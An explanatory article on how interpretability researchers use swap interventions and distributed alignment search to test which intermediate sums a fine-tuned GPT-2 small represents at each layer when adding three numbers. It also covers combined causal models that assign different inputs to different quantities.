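# Whether a transformer layer represents several intermediate quantities at once

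## How researchers test what a transformer layer represents

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns text into lists of numbers, changes those numbers in a series of stages called layers, and computes its output from the last layer's results. Anyone with access to the network can read the numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out with them.

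An intermediate quantity is a value computed on the way from input to output. For example, a person adding three numbers X, Y and Z will probably add two of them first, producing a partial sum such as X+Y. Researchers can test which layer of a network, if any, represents that sum. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They found that several competing candidates for the intermediate quantity each passed the test only partly, at the same middle layers.

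### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The prompt "X+Y+Z=", with numbers in place of the letters, gives six tokens. For each token position, the network keeps a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and its vectors have 768 entries each. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the initial token vectors plus everything the layers have added so far.

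In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In GPT-2, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at Y can contain information about X but not about Z. The sum X+Y can therefore appear at the Y position, but any quantity that involves Z can appear only at the Z position or the equals sign.

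In this literature, "what layer 7 represents" means what the residual stream contains just after layer 7. For the addition prompt, that is 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream persists until a later layer removes it, so writing X+Y does not by itself erase X. The architecture leaves plenty of room for the residual stream to hold several quantities at once.

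### Local and distributed representation

The simplest way for a layer to represent a quantity would be local representation, in which a single neuron (here, one entry of the vector) is devoted to that quantity. In distributed representation, many neurons together encode a quantity, and each may also help encode others. There is little reason to expect local representation in the residual stream, because its individual entries have no special role. If all its vectors were rotated and the layers' weights were rotated to match, the network would behave exactly as before.

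Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose a layer has to hold P = X+Y and also Z, and that it does so like this:

- neuron 1 = 0.8 P − 0.6 Z
- neuron 2 = 0.6 P + 0.8 Z

On the input (4, 2, 8), P is 6 and Z is 8, so neuron 1 has activation 0 and neuron 2 has activation 10. Both quantities can be recovered from weighted sums of these activations, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 and −0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. P lies along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and Z along (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles to each other, but neither lines up with a single neuron. In a real layer, a quantity may need more than one direction, and the space those directions span is called a subspace.

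### A causal model and a swap

To test whether a layer holds X+Y, a researcher first writes the hypothesis down as a causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define one as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, together with a rule for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. For the hypothesis "first X+Y, then add Z" there are three input variables, one intermediate variable P and an output O, with two rules:

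$$P = X + Y, \qquad O = P + Z$$

Other causal models give the same answers. P could be Y+Z, with X added at the end, or just X, with Y and Z added later. P could also be the whole sum X+Y+Z, which the output then copies. This is the trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer, so it contains nothing about the steps. If X, Y and Z each run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs, and all these models are right on every one, so checking the network's answers cannot distinguish between them.

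An intervention can. In an interchange intervention, or swap, the researcher runs a base input while setting one part of the system to the value it takes on a second input, the source. Take (4, 2, 8) as the base and (3, 9, 7) as the source, a pair that Pîslar and colleagues use to explain the method. On the base, P is 4+2 = 6 and the output is 14. On the source, P is 3+9 = 12. Now run the base with P set to 12 and leave Z at 8: the output is 20. (The paper prints 11 and 19 for the last two values, which is a slip in the addition.)

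The researcher then makes the same swap in the network as in the causal model. They pick the part of the layer thought to carry P, record its values while the network processes 3+9+7, substitute them while it processes 4+2+8, and let the remaining layers run. The proposed match between P and that part of the network is called an alignment. If the network now answers 20, the result supports both the causal model and the alignment. An answer of 14 would mean that the swap made no difference, and 19, the sum of 3+9+7, would suggest that the swapped part carried the complete answer.

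One swap proves little, though. The table gives the output that each rival causal model predicts for this pair.

| Intermediate variable P | P on the base (4, 2, 8) | P on the source (3, 9, 7) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Y | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| Z | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| X+Y | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Y+Z | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| X+Z | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| X+Y+Z | 14 | 19 | 19 |

An answer of 20 fits both X+Y and Y+Z because X and Z each fall by one between base and source. If the source were (3, 9, 8) instead, the predicted answer would be 20 for X+Y and 21 for Y+Z. Researchers therefore run swaps on many base-source pairs.

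Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) set out this way of testing networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using the addition of three numbers, X, Y and Z, as an example. They took values from the layer when the input was (4, 5, 6) and swapped them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If those values represent X+Y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They also explained why they used swaps instead of training a second, small model (a probe) to read X+Y from the layer. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, whereas a swap changes the output only if later layers depend on what was replaced.

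### Distributed alignment search

In a distributed representation, a researcher cannot swap one quantity by choosing a list of neurons to swap. In the two-neuron layer above, the source (3, 9, 7) has P = 12 and Z = 7, which gives activations of 5.4 and 12.8. Suppose the rest of the network correctly recovers P and Z and adds them. If the researcher swaps only neuron 1, the state becomes (5.4, 10) and the output is 15.08. If she swaps only neuron 2, the output is 17.92. Swapping P alone would give 20, so she might wrongly conclude from these results that the layer does not represent X+Y.

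*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a tiny network that computes "p and q" and whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees. Swapping the value of a single neuron gives outputs that the causal model does not predict. Rotating the representation back by 20 degrees and swapping one of the new coordinates gives outputs that match all of the model's predictions. The paper's method for finding the right rotation when it isn't known in advance is called distributed alignment search (DAS).

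1. Choose a layer, a causal model with a variable P, and a number k of dimensions that P may occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, and treat the first k rotated coordinates as the carrier of P.
3. For a pair of inputs, rotate the base activations and the source activations, copy the k coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
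4. Compare the network's output with the output that the causal model predicts for the same swap, and adjust the rotation a little to reduce the mismatch.
5. Repeat over many pairs.

Training changes only the rotation, while the network's weights and the causal model stay fixed. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch, and it falls smoothly as the network puts more probability on the answer the causal model predicts, so gradient descent (the usual method for training networks) can minimize it.

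In symbols, let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the layer's activations on base and source, each a vector of $n$ numbers, and let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ rows are the learned directions, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The swap replaces $h_b$ by

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top}\left(R\,h_s - R\,h_b\right)$$

The bracket is the difference between source and base along the chosen directions, and adding it doesn't change any component at right angles to them. In the two-neuron layer, n is 2, k is 1 and the correct $R$ is (0.8, 0.6), so $R\,h_b$ = 6 and $R\,h_s$ = 12. The difference of 6, spread back over the two neurons, adds 4.8 to the first and 3.6 to the second. The new state, (4.8, 13.6), has P = 12 and Z = 8, so the rest of the network outputs 20. Only this direction, or the same direction with its sign reversed, gives the predicted output for every pair. In the experiments on GPT-2 small,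 Pîslar and colleagues searched the whole residual stream at a layer, across all six positions together, with k set to 64, 128 or 256.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The score for a causal model under a given alignment is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. Write $D$ for the set of base–source pairs, $N_{b \leftarrow s}$ for the network's output on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, and $C_{b \leftarrow s}$ for the causal model's output after the matching swap. Then

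$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{b \leftarrow s} = C_{b \leftarrow s}\,\right]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. Researchers use the score as their measure of faithfulness, that is, of how well a causal model describes the network's own computation. It is a stricter standard than getting the task right: a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low IIA for a particular causal model.

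Aligning variables with directions instead of neurons made a large difference in practice. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network that took two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The natural causal model has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. The best alignment with whole groups of neurons reached an IIA of 0.73, where guessing gives about 0.5. DAS reached 1.00 on the same network. They also tested DAS on networks with random weights, and it could not reach scores this high unless the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

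A perfect score still leaves some doubt about what a layer represents. In a second experiment from the same paper, BERT, an earlier language model from Google, had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word (such as "taxi" instead of "car"). DAS found a subspace at layer 9 where every swap succeeded for the variable "the first word entails the second". But the researchers could split this subspace almost perfectly (IIA up to 0.98) into one part for the identity of the first word and another for the identity of the second. The layer therefore represented the identities of both words, and the swap had transferred them together. In the matching task, the same search for an input to the relation scored at chance, so that network seems to have computed the relation itself.

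The same ambiguity arises with addition. If a layer stores X and Y separately and has not yet added them, swapping the subspace that contains both will still make the network compute 3+9+8 = 20, as the hypothesis X+Y predicts. A high IIA for X+Y therefore shows that the subspace contains the information about X and Y that later layers need, but not that the addition has already happened. Showing that also requires evidence that X and Y can no longer be replaced separately within the subspace.

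Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a causal model is mostly right if 70 percent of swaps succeed, or whether it could be a completely misleading description. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that a single overall score gives little indication of the inputs on which a hypothesis holds. Two very different networks can have almost the same IIA. If a hypothesis always holds for swaps within a group of 84 percent of the inputs, and fails for every other pair, the IIA is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.71. If the hypothesis is a rough approximation everywhere and fails on three swaps in ten at random, the IIA is 0.70.

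### Four claims about clean variables

Many researchers in this area hope to go through a network layer by layer and write down what it has computed so far. This idea combines four claims, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

1. Each layer has interpretable variables. For the addition task, this means that at every layer some quantity a person would recognise, such as X or X+Y, has an IIA close to 1. In the middle layers the trivial model cannot count as support, because a swap of everything relevant to the answer passes its test wherever the adding takes place.
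2. The variables are the same for all inputs. A layer that held X+Y when X is small and Y+Z when X is large would have an interpretable variable on each input, and no single one for the whole task.
3. A researcher can change each variable independently. In the two-neuron layer, P went from 6 to 12 while Z stayed at 8. Compare a layer that keeps separate records of X, Y and X+Y, all of which later layers use. Setting only the record of X+Y to 12 leaves X at 4 and Y at 2, a combination that no input produces, and the output then depends on how later layers weigh the conflicting records. The formal theory in Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* has a requirement of this kind built in: its interventions on distributed features have to behave like settings of separate variables.
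4. Only one such set of variables is correct. Infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps, and the claim is that swaps rule out all of them except one (or except trivial rewordings of one).

In simultaneous representation, a layer holds several quantities on the same input, such as X+Y and Z in separate subspaces. All four claims can still be true in this case, because a set of variables may have more than one member. In input-dependent representation, the layer holds different quantities on different inputs, such as X+Y on some and Y+Z on others, so the claim of sameness across inputs is false. Partial scores for X+Y and Y+Z at the same layer are not enough to tell which kind of representation is present.

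## Partly accurate sums in the middle layers of GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues chose the three-number task because it is easy to list ways of solving it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (trained it further on this one task) until it added any three numbers from 1 to 10 correctly. They replaced the network's usual output, a probability for each possible next token, with a classifier that uses the vector at the equals sign to pick a sum from 3 to 30. The fine-tuning set had 2,560 examples, but there are only 1,000 possible inputs. The set therefore probably included most of them, and the network may have memorized some answers instead of learning to add.

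They then tested the seven causal models from the earlier table, which range from P = X to P = X+Y+Z. For each model, they ran DAS at every layer and trained each search on 256,000 of the million possible base–source pairs. Subspace size made little difference to the results.

### Scores by layer

In layers 1 to 4, the causal models for X, Y and Z all have a high IIA, so later layers still use each number separately. At layer 11, only the model for X+Y+Z has a high IIA, and Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network has finished adding by then. Between these layers the scores change gradually, and there is no single layer at which X+Y replaces the separate numbers. The models for X+Y and Z score higher than the other candidates there, but both are only partly accurate.

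The trivial model, with P = X+Y+Z, has a perfect IIA at every layer, as expected, because it passes whichever layers do the addition. The perfect score also shows that 256 of the residual stream's 4,608 dimensions are enough to carry everything that affects the answer.

Adding Y and Z first would work just as well, so the task itself doesn't explain X+Y's lead over Y+Z and X+Z. Pîslar and colleagues think the lead is probably due to causal attention, which keeps information about Z out of the vector at Y.

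This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their search covered all six positions together, so it cannot show whether X+Y is at the Y position. Larger models can also manage without a running total there. In *All for One* (2025), Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, had to add three numbers with most of its attention switched off. In the first layers, each position could use only its own token. After that, only the last position could receive information from the others. Performance stayed high, even though no earlier position could have added the first two numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly finds that particular attention modules in several models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, bring the numbers to the final position, and it looks for the addition in later layers.

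If GPT-2 small works in the same way, the addition happens at the equals sign, where all three numbers are available. Causal attention would then not obviously favor X+Y. A search restricted to the Y position would help settle this. If swaps at that position alone passed the test for X+Y, later layers would have to get their information about X from there.

### What a pass shows

Pîslar and colleagues distinguish five states a layer could be in: it has added nothing, X+Y, Y+Z, X+Z, or all three numbers. They do not work out which of the seven causal models should pass in each state, but this can be derived from the definition of a swap alone, as shown below. The subscripts b and s stand for base and source.

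If a layer holds X, Y and Z in separate subspaces and has not added any of them together, swapping one subspace passes the test for the number it holds. Swapping two together passes the test for the sum of their numbers, as the earlier example with 3 + 9 + 8 showed, and swapping all three passes the test for X+Y+Z. All seven causal models therefore pass at this layer, even though it has done no addition.

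Even a one-dimensional subspace, which is too small to hold both numbers, can pass the test for X+Y before the network has added X and Y. Suppose one neuron's activation is X and another's is Y. On the base (4, 2, 8) from the earlier example the two activations are 4 and 2, and on the source (3, 9, 7) they are 3 and 9. Swapping only the direction that points equally along both neurons changes the total of the two activations from 6 to 12 and keeps their difference at 2, so they become 7 and 5. Later layers then compute 7 + 5 + 8 = 20, as the causal model for X+Y predicts.

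If a layer has replaced X and Y with their sum and holds Z separately, then X+Y, Z and X+Y+Z pass. X, Y, X+Z and Y+Z fail because each of these swaps would have to take one of X and Y from the source and the other from the base, and the layer no longer carries them separately. If the layer holds only the full sum, only X+Y+Z passes.

| Quantities tested | Nothing added | X+Y added | Y+Z added | X+Z added | Everything added |
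|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X+Y and Z | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Y+Z and X | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| X+Z and Y | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| X+Y+Z | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The first three rows each contain two quantities because testing one is almost the same as testing the other. Swapping Z should give $X_b + Y_b + Z_s$. If base and source trade places, this becomes $X_s + Y_s + Z_b$, the prediction for swapping X+Y. Inside the network, replacing one part of a layer is likewise the same operation as exchanging base and source and replacing the rest of the layer.

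The equivalence is not exact in this experiment, because DAS could use at most 256 dimensions for either quantity and the rest of the layer is much larger. But the trivial model's perfect score shows that everything relevant to the answer fits into 256 dimensions. If some of those dimensions carry X+Y, DAS should be able to use the rest for Z.

X+Y and Z both have the highest scores in the middle layers, but this counts as a single finding. The evidence of addition is that X+Y scores higher than the quantities that would require separating X from Y. In layers 1 to 4, X and Y still pass on their own, so the results fit a layer that has added nothing, while the results at layer 11 fit a layer that has added everything. The middle layers resemble the "X+Y added" column more than the columns for Y+Z or X+Z, but they don't match it, because X+Y and Z should both score close to 100 percent in that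 column.

### Chance levels

How low a score must be to count as a failure depends on how the researcher chooses the pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that such a score is always an average over some distribution of inputs and interventions, so using a different distribution changes the claim. For example, if every source had the same Z as its base, a swap that copied the source's whole answer would get a perfect score for X+Y.

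Suppose that X, Y and Z are uniform from 1 to 10, and that the base and the source are independent. If a swap does nothing, the network gives the base's answer. That agrees with the causal model for X+Y only when X+Y happens to be the same on both inputs. There is one way to make 2 from two such numbers, there are two ways to make 3, and so on up to ten ways to make 11 and back down to one way to make 20. The chance level is therefore

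$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 9^2 + 10^2 + 9^2 + \dots + 1^2}{100^2} = \frac{670}{10{,}000} = 6.7\%$$

If the swap instead copies the whole answer from the source, the network's output matches the causal model for X+Y only when Z is the same on both inputs, which happens 10 percent of the time. The rates are reversed for a single number such as Z, with a match 10 percent of the time if the swap does nothing and 6.7 percent if it copies the whole answer.

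A swap that transfers partial information can do a little better than this. For example, a layer might hold X+Y and Z on every input, with no other information that the swap or later layers could use. When the layer is tested for X, the correct output is $X_s + Y_b + Z_b$, but the layer contains $X_s$ and $Y_b$ only as parts of the sums $X_s + Y_s$ and $X_b + Y_b$. On the pair from the earlier example, the base's sum of 6 can arise in five ways and the source's sum of 12 in nine ways, and the best possible guess at $X_s + Y_b$ is right one time in nine. Averaged over all pairs, the best guess is right 13.3 percent of the time. No search method can exceed this average, and the same limit applies to Y, Y+Z and X+Z. In a layer that holds only the full sum, a similar argument shows that none of the other six quantities can score above 19 percent.

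Pîslar and colleagues describe all three sums of two numbers as having intermediate accuracy in layers 5 to 11. If Y+Z or X+Z scores clearly above the 13 percent ceiling at any layer, that layer must hold something other than X+Y and Z on at least some inputs.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the middling scores. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, pinning down a score to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ takes at most

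$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent swaps. For one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, that is about 18,400. In their later analysis of layer 7, Pîslar and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 inputs with every other one and ran the swap in both directions, which comes to almost a million swaps per causal model.

### What a middling score could mean

Pîslar and colleagues infer from the partial scores that "for each layer the model represents different quantities for different inputs", and they build combined models on that basis. The scores alone don't justify this inference, because several quite different situations would produce a mid-range IIA. Distinguishing between them requires knowing which pairs failed and what the network output instead.

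Pîslar and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the representation depends on the input. This could be true even if the network used the same algorithm for every input, because it could always add X and Y first but get further on some inputs than on others by a given layer. Suppose that at some layer the network has added nothing on 30 percent of inputs, has added X+Y on 40 percent, and has finished on the other 30 percent. If swaps of X+Y work whenever neither input has finished, they succeed on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of pairs. Swaps of X work only when both inputs are still at the start, which is 9 percent of pairs. Chance successes add a few points to each figure. X+Y and Z would then score higher than the other candidates but far from perfectly, which is the order that Pîslar and colleagues found.

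Work on other models suggests that such differences in timing are realistic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) examines how LLaMA3-8B-Instruct adds two three-digit numbers, using the logit lens, a method that applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer. Over 1,000 additions, the correct answer first ranked top mostly between layers 23 and 31, with a peak at layer 28. By layer 27, the correct answer had therefore already ranked top on some inputs but not on others. The sum was already predictable from the activations at layers 17 to 18, so the delay may partly reflect the additional layers needed to convert the sum into an output token.

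*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applies the logit lens to calculations with an intermediate step. The intermediate result appeared as the top-ranked token on 2,799 of 4,401 prompts, or 63.6 percent. On the remaining prompts, the network may have held the result in a form that the logit lens cannot read, which weakens the evidence that the network represents the result only for some inputs.

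Swaps that nearly always work within groups of inputs but often fail between them are expected if the representation depends on the input, but they can also appear when a layer holds the same quantity for every input. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a simple comparison, and purposely searched for the final answer at a point where the network had not yet computed it. At one position in layer 7, DAS reached an IIA of about 0.78. The swaps worked within two groups of inputs, depending on whether "A and B" was true, and did much worse between them. However, they also found C at this position, and C equals the final answer whenever "A and B" is false. With each comparison true half the time, a position that always holds C should score 0.81 for the final answer, close to the measured value. The groups therefore seem to come from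 testing the wrong quantity, and need not mean that the layer holds different quantities for different groups.

Simultaneous representation lowers a score only if the quantities overlap. A layer that holds only X+Y and Z passes the test for both. But suppose the layer also holds an early version of the full sum, and later layers average the two routes to the answer. Swapping X+Y in the usual example gives 20 by one route and leaves 14 on the other, so the network outputs 17. Swapping the early sum as well doesn't help, because it brings in the source's value of Z. Failures would then occur within single inputs, without the inputs having to fall into groups. The network's output would lie between the base's answer and the predicted one, or the network would split its probability between the two.

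A layer might also represent a single quantity only roughly. IIA counts a near miss as a complete failure. If the network's answers after a swap were correct, one too low and one too high equally often, the IIA would be 0.33, even though the layer had X+Y almost right. *Modular Arithmetic* argues that language models add digit by digit, which suggests another way a layer could be imprecise. If a swap could replace the units digit of X+Y but not the tens digit, it would succeed for the 53 percent of pairs in which the two sums have the same tens digit, and almost all the failures would be off by exactly ten.

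Li and colleagues found a coarse representation in Llama-3.1-8B when they tested a subspace trained to carry a city's language without related facts such as its country. The subspace's overall IIA was 14.3 percent. About 98 percent of swaps worked within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones, but swaps between languages generally failed. So coarse representation can produce clusters too, and the size of the errors is often a better sign of coarseness than the grouping of the inputs.

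The alignment may also be at fault. As Geiger and colleagues explain, DAS replaces a brute-force search over alignments with gradient descent, which is much faster but may not find the best subspace. It also considers only linear subspaces, so it can miss a quantity that the network represents along a curve. If poor alignments were responsible, scores should vary between runs with different starting rotations, and a better search should raise them. The similar results for 64, 128 and 256 dimensions suggest that the subspaces were not too small, but they don't rule out a nonlinear representation. Because X+Y and Z are nearly equivalent, if one scored much higher than the other at the same layer, the search for the lower-scoring one probably failed.

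Lastly, the swap can put the layer into a state that no input produces, and later layers may respond in ways that reveal little about normal operation. This is less of a worry here than in many other tasks. Every value of X+Y from 2 to 20 occurs with every value of Z, so setting X+Y to 12 and leaving Z at 8 should produce the same state as an ordinary input such as (4, 8, 8). That holds only if X+Y and Z are all that matters at the layer. If traces of the base's X = 4 and Y = 2 remain and later layers use them, no ordinary input would produce that combination. Failed swaps would then often give answers that fit neither input and none of the seven causal models, and the activations after those swaps would be unusually far from those of ordinary inputs. The swap can also raise a score artificially if it makes the network use a part of the layer that it does not normally use.

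## Assigning different inputs to different intermediate quantities

Pîslar and colleagues respond to the partial scores by dropping the requirement that one causal model fit every input. They divide the inputs into groups, give each group its own causal model, and use the trivial model for inputs that none of the others describes well enough. They interpret the middle layers as representing different quantities for different inputs, and the grouping is a specific hypothesis about which inputs go with which quantity.

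### Combined models

A combined model joins several causal models that have the same inputs and output but different intermediate variables. The researcher divides the possible inputs into non-overlapping groups $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$, one for each causal model. If $P_j$ is the intermediate variable of causal model $j$ and $F_j$ is its usual rule, then its rule in the combined model is

$$P_j = \begin{cases} F_j(X,Y,Z) & \text{if } (X,Y,Z) \in \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

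The null value $\varnothing$ means that the variable is inactive for that input. The output follows the rule of whichever causal model is active.

Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the definition by splitting the inputs according to the size of X. The table adds an example input for each group.

| Group | Causal model | Example input | Active variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 1 to 3 | X+Y first, then Z | (2, 5, 9) | X+Y = 7 | 7 + 9 = 16 |
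| X is 4 to 6 | Y+Z first, then X | (5, 5, 9) | Y+Z = 14 | 5 + 14 = 19 |
| X is 7 to 10 | trivial model | (8, 5, 9) | X+Y+Z = 22 | 22 |

This split is only an illustration. In the experiments, the groups come from the results of swaps and may not fit any short description, such as "X is at most 3".

A combined model assigns each input exactly one causal model, so it can describe a layer that represents different quantities for different inputs, but not one that represents several quantities at once for the same input. If a layer has not added anything yet for some input, that input can pass the tests for X, X+Y and Y+Z, but the combined model still puts it in a single group. An input's placement in the X+Y group is therefore not evidence that the layer lacks Y+Z for that input.

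Pîslar and colleagues also reuse the subspace that DAS found for each causal model when it trained on all inputs, instead of training new alignments for the groups. If X+Y is present for only some inputs, DAS had to find that subspace while also trying to fit inputs for which X+Y was the wrong quantity. Training on one group alone might find a better subspace and a larger group.

### Groups in which every swap succeeds

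Before combined models were introduced, Geiger, Richardson and Potts looked for the inputs that a causal model explains in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. Their causal model computes one intermediate variable, the relation between the two differing words (which of them is more general), and reverses this relation if the sentences contain a negation.

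They picked the most promising of 36 places in the network and ran a swap there for every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. They then built a graph with the examples as nodes and an edge between two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted output. The causal model correctly predicts every swap within a clique, a group in which every pair has an edge. No fast method is known for finding the largest clique in a graph, so they used a greedy search, which found cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

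The largest group has 98 examples, less than 4 percent of the total. But if swaps had made BERT's answer random, so that half of all pairs had an edge, we would expect fewer than 10⁻⁸ groups with more than 20 members. The group's examples also use only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset, which suggests that the group covers a particular area of vocabulary.

They also required each group to contain some pairs for which the swap changes the output. If the predicted answer never changed within a group, replacing completely irrelevant numbers would also pass every test. Geiger and colleagues kept this condition in 2021, when they searched for perfect groups among 1,000 examples from a harder dataset of sentence pairs. They found large groups in BERT, which was right on 88 percent of the test examples, and much smaller ones in an LSTM, an older type of network that was right on 46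 percent.

Pîslar and colleagues consider this approach too rigid because a single failed swap disqualifies a group. As a rough example, suppose a causal model is right about all 1,000 inputs, but an unrelated problem makes swaps fail at random for 1 percent of pairs. The largest group with no failed swaps would probably have no more than about 360 members, based on a count of the possible groups. This noise could therefore make a correct model appear to cover only about a third of the inputs.

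### The evaluation graph and the greedy search

Pîslar and colleagues keep the graph but allow some swaps to fail. They build a separate evaluation graph for each causal model. Every possible input is a node, so each graph in the addition task has 1,000 nodes. The weight of an edge depends on how many of the two possible swaps succeed.

Take the inputs (4, 2, 8) and (3, 9, 7) again, and test X+Y. With (4, 2, 8) as the base, the predicted output is 12 + 8 = 20. With (3, 9, 7) as the base, it is 6 + 7 = 13. The edge has weight 1 if the network gives both of these answers, 0.5 if it gives only one, and 0 if it gives neither. For a group of n inputs with edge weights $w_{ij}$, the average weight

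$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}$$

is the share of successful swaps between different members of the group. The search for groups then works as follows.

1. Choose a threshold λ, the lowest IIA that a group may have.
2. For each causal model, sort the inputs by how well they are connected in its graph, with the best-connected first.
3. Go down the list and add inputs to the group while its IIA stays at or above λ.
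4. Compare the groups for the different causal models, keep the largest, and assign its inputs to that causal model.
5. Remove those inputs and repeat with the remaining ones. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial model.

The paper's worked example has eight inputs, two causal models and a threshold of 0.4. The better causal model has a total edge weight of 8 over 28 pairs, which gives an IIA of 0.29. The search finds five inputs with an IIA of 0.45 among themselves. The other causal model has no edges between the remaining three inputs, so they go to the trivial model, and the result covers five of the eight inputs.

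The paper gives two versions of step 3. In the main text, the search stops at the first input that would break the threshold. In the pseudocode and the worked example, it skips that input and continues down the list. The choice of version could make a large difference at a threshold of 1, where a single failed swap near the top of the list would end the search in the first version. Both versions are greedy, so they may miss a larger group.

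### Strength and faithfulness at layer 7

The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it assigns to something other than the trivial model:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{number of possible inputs}}$$

The split by the size of X has a strength of 0.6. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0, because the hypothesis specifies nothing about the steps. Assigning every input to X+Y gives a strength of 1, but the faithfulness is only the partial score from the layer-by-layer results. A researcher can choose a point between these extremes by changing λ.

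Part of this trade-off comes from averaging. Suppose X+Y is exactly right for 800 of the 1,000 inputs, so that every swap within the 800 succeeds, and all other swaps succeed 10 percent of the time by chance. At a threshold of 1, the X+Y group has about 800 members. It can grow to 823 at a threshold of 0.95, 848 at 0.9, and 907 at 0.8. X+Y is wrong for the extra members, but the 800 correct inputs keep the average above the threshold. Strength at a lower threshold can therefore exceed the share of inputs for which the hypothesis is true.

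At layer 7 of the addition network, Pîslar and colleagues tried thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. Combining X+Y with X or Y covered more inputs than any of these causal models did alone. The same was true of combining Z with Y+Z or X+Z. The combination of all the causal models was strongest overall. These advantages appeared at thresholds from 0.9 to 1, but at 0.8 the single and combined models reached similar strengths. The averaging effect may explain this similarity, because a single causal model can be assigned many inputs that it doesn't describe when the threshold is low.

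The four pairings provide roughly two separate findings. Z is nearly equivalent to X+Y, and X is nearly equivalent to Y+Z, so combining X with X+Y and combining Z with Y+Z both examine whether some inputs pass the test for X+Y and others pass the test for Y+Z. Similarly, the other two pairings both examine X+Y and X+Z.

The gains from combining X with X+Y suggest either that the network adds Y and Z first for some inputs, or that some inputs pass the test for X without the layer representing X separately. If the network always added X and Y first and was only further along on some inputs than on others, combining the two would gain nothing. X could then pass only on inputs where the network had added nothing yet, and X+Y passes on those inputs too, so the X+Y group would already include every input that X could contribute.

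### What a large group shows

The size of the groups can help distinguish failures concentrated on certain inputs from failures scattered over all of them. The following calculations are not in the paper. If a share p of the inputs holds X+Y, and only swaps within that share succeed except by chance, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} \approx p^2 + (1 - p^2)\,c$$

where c is the chance of success for the other swaps. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, this gives 0.64 + 0.036, or about 68 percent.

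Failures scattered at random over all pairs could also produce an IIA of 68 percent, but they would leave only small perfect groups. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2018), in *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, derived how large the best-connected group in a random graph is likely to be. For n nodes, a probability q that any two are joined, and a required share γ of edges within the group, its size is close to

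$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln n - \ln\ln n + \ln\frac{e\,\alpha}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \alpha = \gamma \ln\frac{\gamma}{q} + (1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{1-q}$$

For a perfect group, γ is 1 and α is ln(1/q). With 1,000 inputs and q = 0.68, the largest perfect group has about 23 members if the two swaps for a pair always succeed or fail together. If they fail independently, both succeed for only 46 percent of pairs, and the largest perfect group has 13 or 14. Requiring only 95 percent of edges raises the 23 to about 34, and requiring only 90 percent raises it to about 49. The formula is exact only for very large graphs, but an error of ten or twenty members hardly matters when the alternative is a group of 800.

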